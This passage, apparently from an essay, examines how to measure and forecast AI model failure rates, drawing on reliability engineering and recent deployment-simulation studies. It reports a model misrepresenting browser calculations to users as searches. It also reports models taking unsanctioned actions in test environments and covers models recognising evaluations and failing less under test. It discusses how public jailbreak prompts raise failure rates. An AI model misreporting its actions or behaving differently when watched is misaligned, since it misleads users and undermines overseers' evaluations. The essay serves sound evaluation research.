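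Developers can also check these rates against real traffic. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in ChatGPT. They made similar predictions for earlier models in retrospect. The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 messages might be predicted as 15 or about 7.

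The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse, and it was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages and later measured 35.2. Most of that error seems to come from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which better engineering could reduce.

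### What a rate is good for

Unlike a list of known faults, a failure rate can show which faults deserve attention. Zhao illustrates this with an old study of IBM software, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Fixing a hundred of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas fixing one fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, a long list of successful jailbreaks doesn't show a developer which ones deserve attention if the aim is to protect ordinary users, who may never send any of them.

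Failure rates also help with forecasting and staffing. Williams and colleagues correctly predicted whether the real rate of a category of disallowed content would rise or fall in 92 percent of cases, while predictions based on OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts were right in 54 percent. Both figures cover only categories where the two methods could be compared and the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. For staffing, if a company handles 50,000 queries a day, one in 1,000 goes wrong and each correction takes ten minutes, it needs about eight hours of staff time a day for corrections.

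The same rate can be negligible for a user and serious for the operator. Here is what one failure in a million means at different scales:

| Who is counting | Queries per day | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| One frequent user | 20 | one in 137 years |
| A company's support service | 50,000 | one every 20 days |
| The operator of a popular model | 1 billion | 1,000 a day |

The user can reasonably ignore the risk, but the operator can't, at least if the failures are serious, because about 365,000 of them will happen in a year. To expect less than one failure a year, the operator would need a failure rate below about three per trillion queries.

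Aviation has long used this kind of reasoning. The usual requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider this strict requirement reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

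### How small a rate testing can confirm

A reasonable requirement may be impossible to verify. Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would be about 114 years, and a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure probability.

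They make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. A chatbot is closer to this exception than to a flight-control system, since its operator can run many copies at once on unrelated prompts. A large developer can manage three million test prompts, which are enough to support a bound of one in a million if none fails.

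Three million is still small compared with the traffic. Littlewood and Strigini calculate what an observer should expect after a period t₀ without failures. If the observer starts with no information about the failure rate, the chance of getting through a further period t is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

The chance is therefore one half when t = t₀. If we count queries instead of hours, a model that has produced three million safe test outputs has an even chance of producing another three million without a failure. At a billion queries a day, it would produce that many in a little over four minutes. Its chance of getting through the whole day without a failure is 0.3 percent.

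An observer with good reasons to expect a low failure rate would be more optimistic, but most of that confidence would come from those reasons and little from the test. To confirm the operator's target of three failures per trillion outputs by direct sampling, a tester would need about 1.1 trillion outputs without a failure, which is three years of the operator's entire traffic.

Fixing each failure as it appears doesn't remove the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to be fixed first, and later fixes tend to help less. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

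Computing has since become much cheaper, and in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that testers can now run far more simulated tests. However, they expect doubts about the test equipment and the oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output is correct, to become more important. For a language model, the oracle is the judge, whose false alarms can easily outnumber very rare failures.

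Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Designers can avoid relying on an unverifiable claim by adding other protection. Under the British nuclear guidelines that their 1993 paper cites, nobody could assume a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed a lower risk had to add separate safety systems.

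### Objections to an average

The choice of prompts determines the failure rate, and the effect can be very large. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something unsanctioned ranged from zero in some test environments to 53 percent in another. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 6.4 percent of all runs, but weighting the 11 environments equally lowers the figure to 1.8 percent, because the two environments where it misbehaved also had the most runs.

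The same is true of ordinary software, so reliability engineers state whose use the rate describes. For example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested GPT-4o on two sets of reading questions, and Zhao reports its scores as 90.9 and 55.2 percent. A user whose questions are nine-tenths of the first kind should expect about 87 percent correct answers, and one with the opposite mix about 59 percent. If testers publish a rate for each kind of prompt, readers can weight the rates by their own mix of prompts, but they can't do this for kinds that nobody tested. Even OpenAI's rates from real traffic exclude its business customers and people who don't let the company use their conversations to improve its models.

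**Updates change p.** A measured rate applies to one version of a system, including its hidden instructions and filters. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, though changes to the hidden instructions may have caused some of this variation. Evaluators can account for this by dating each measurement and repeating it.

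Old measurements still have some value. For 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5 when GPT-5.4 replaced its predecessor. Over all 20, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. But a developer can't know in advance which rates will change little, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that even an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one of any size.

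Failures can cluster because many people use the same model and can all receive the same bad answer at once. Suppose a day's billion queries cover 1,000 topics, with a million queries each. Each topic has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong for everyone that day, and there are no other failures. The expected number of failures is still 1,000 a day, but there are none on 999 days out of 1,000, and about once every three years a million people get a wrong answer on the same day.

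The average is correct in both situations, because expected numbers add up whether or not the failures are independent. It just isn't enough for planning, and the operator also needs to know how large a bad day could be. Clustering makes tests less informative too. If 2,000 test outputs come from 100 users with 20 each, and the correlation between one user's results is 0.5, they contain about as much information as

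$$\frac{2000}{1+19\times0.5}\approx190$$

independent outputs. A confidence interval that ignores this will be much too narrow.

Adding a second model as a safeguard may help less than the two models' separate failure rates suggest. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even independently written programs tend to fail together, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose 1 percent of prompts are hard, and two models each fail on a random half of the hard prompts, independently of each other, and on nothing else. Each model then has a failure rate of 0.5 percent. Treating their failures as independent across all prompts would give a joint failure rate of 0.0025 percent, but the true rate is 0.25 percent, a hundred times higher.

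**A count of failures doesn't reflect their severity.** A clumsy email and a leaked medical record each count as one failure. Rabanser and colleagues therefore multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. But an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4 percent of tasks then has the same risk score as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1 percent. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average because averaging can hide rare disasters.

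Reporting a separate rate for each level of severity seems better. Zhao suggests a rule of this kind, under which a hypothetical billing service would pass only if the upper 95 percent confidence bound on its rate of serious failures were below 2.5 percent. A service with an estimated rate of 1.8 percent and an upper bound of 2.9 percent would not pass.

The most severe failures may also be the rarest and so the hardest to measure. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, behaviour that rare could still occur almost 5,000 times a day.

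**A model may recognize the test.** This is the most difficult objection because extra samples don't correct the error. Suppose a model fails 1 percent of the time in use. If it recognizes 95 percent of test prompts as tests, never fails on those, and fails at its usual rate on the rest, its measured failure rate will be about 0.05 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

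Using prompts from real conversations helps a great deal. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, the model answered yes for 5.4 percent of real traffic, 5.1 percent of simulated traffic and nearly 100 percent of some traditional tests. These answers don't show how often the model considers the question unprompted, or whether it then behaves differently. But OpenAI found a similar match between real and simulated traffic when it searched the models' written reasoning for mentions of tests or oversight. The objection therefore seems answerable for ordinary chats, but it remains serious for dangerous situations that haven't yet occurred in real use, because testers have to invent them.

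### When an adversary chooses the prompts

All these replies assume that users don't choose prompts in order to make the model fail. Suppose a model receives a billion queries a day and one in a million fails. Somebody discovers an unusual prompt that makes the model fail 30 percent of the time and posts it online, and a million people try it the next day. They cause about 300,000 additional failures, so the overall rate rises from one in a million to about 300 in a million, even though neither the model nor p(x) for any prompt has changed.

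A failure rate averaged over the prompts that attackers sent last month describes only that month, because attackers respond to the model and its defences, and the distribution of prompts shifts when either changes. For this reason, Zhao excludes adaptive attackers from his reliability claims and recommends adversarial testing and worst-case or game-theoretic reasoning instead. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also treat security as a separate property that requires an explicit account of the attacker.

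A fall in the average failure probability can be misleading. If a developer fixes 99 percent of the prompts that cause failures, and all were equally common and equally likely to fail, the average falls by 99 percent, but an attacker who already has one of the remaining prompts is unaffected. An attacker still searching at random needs about a hundred times as many tries, which helps, but how much depends on the attacker's budget.

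The failure probability for a single prompt is still useful once a jailbreak is public, because a developer can measure the jailbreak's success rate before and after a repair. ASR@k is also useful, but it only applies to attackers limited to the methods tested. An attacker with a better method may succeed much more often.

### What worst-query risk adds

Worst-query risk, the highest p(x) among n prompts from a stated distribution, avoids one weakness of an average because a single very dangerous prompt can't disappear among thousands of safe ones. It answers the other objections less well:

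| Objection | Does worst-query risk meet it? |
|---|---|
| The choice of prompts determines the rate | No, because the n prompts still come from a chosen distribution |
| Updates change p | No, the tester has to measure again |
| Failures cluster | Partly: it reveals a prompt that fails repeatedly, but not how many people will send it |
| A count ignores severity | Only if the judge counts nothing but severe failures |
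| The model may notice the test | No |
| Attackers adapt and share prompts | Only for attackers who keep drawing from the tested distribution |

Clustering is less of a problem if the tester chooses a larger unit than the query. A company usually gives its chatbot one set of hidden instructions, called a system prompt, that affects every customer. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for different businesses and personalities, and measured how likely each made Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned answer, such as one that increased its own power. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 system prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a method that assumed a bell curve. The questions were artificial and multiple-choice, so the results may not carry over to open-ended work.

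Jones and colleagues also suggest that operators could keep measuring the highest p(x) and updating the forecast while a model is in use. This would help with model updates and gradual changes in use. It could also detect a new attack, but only after someone had started using it.
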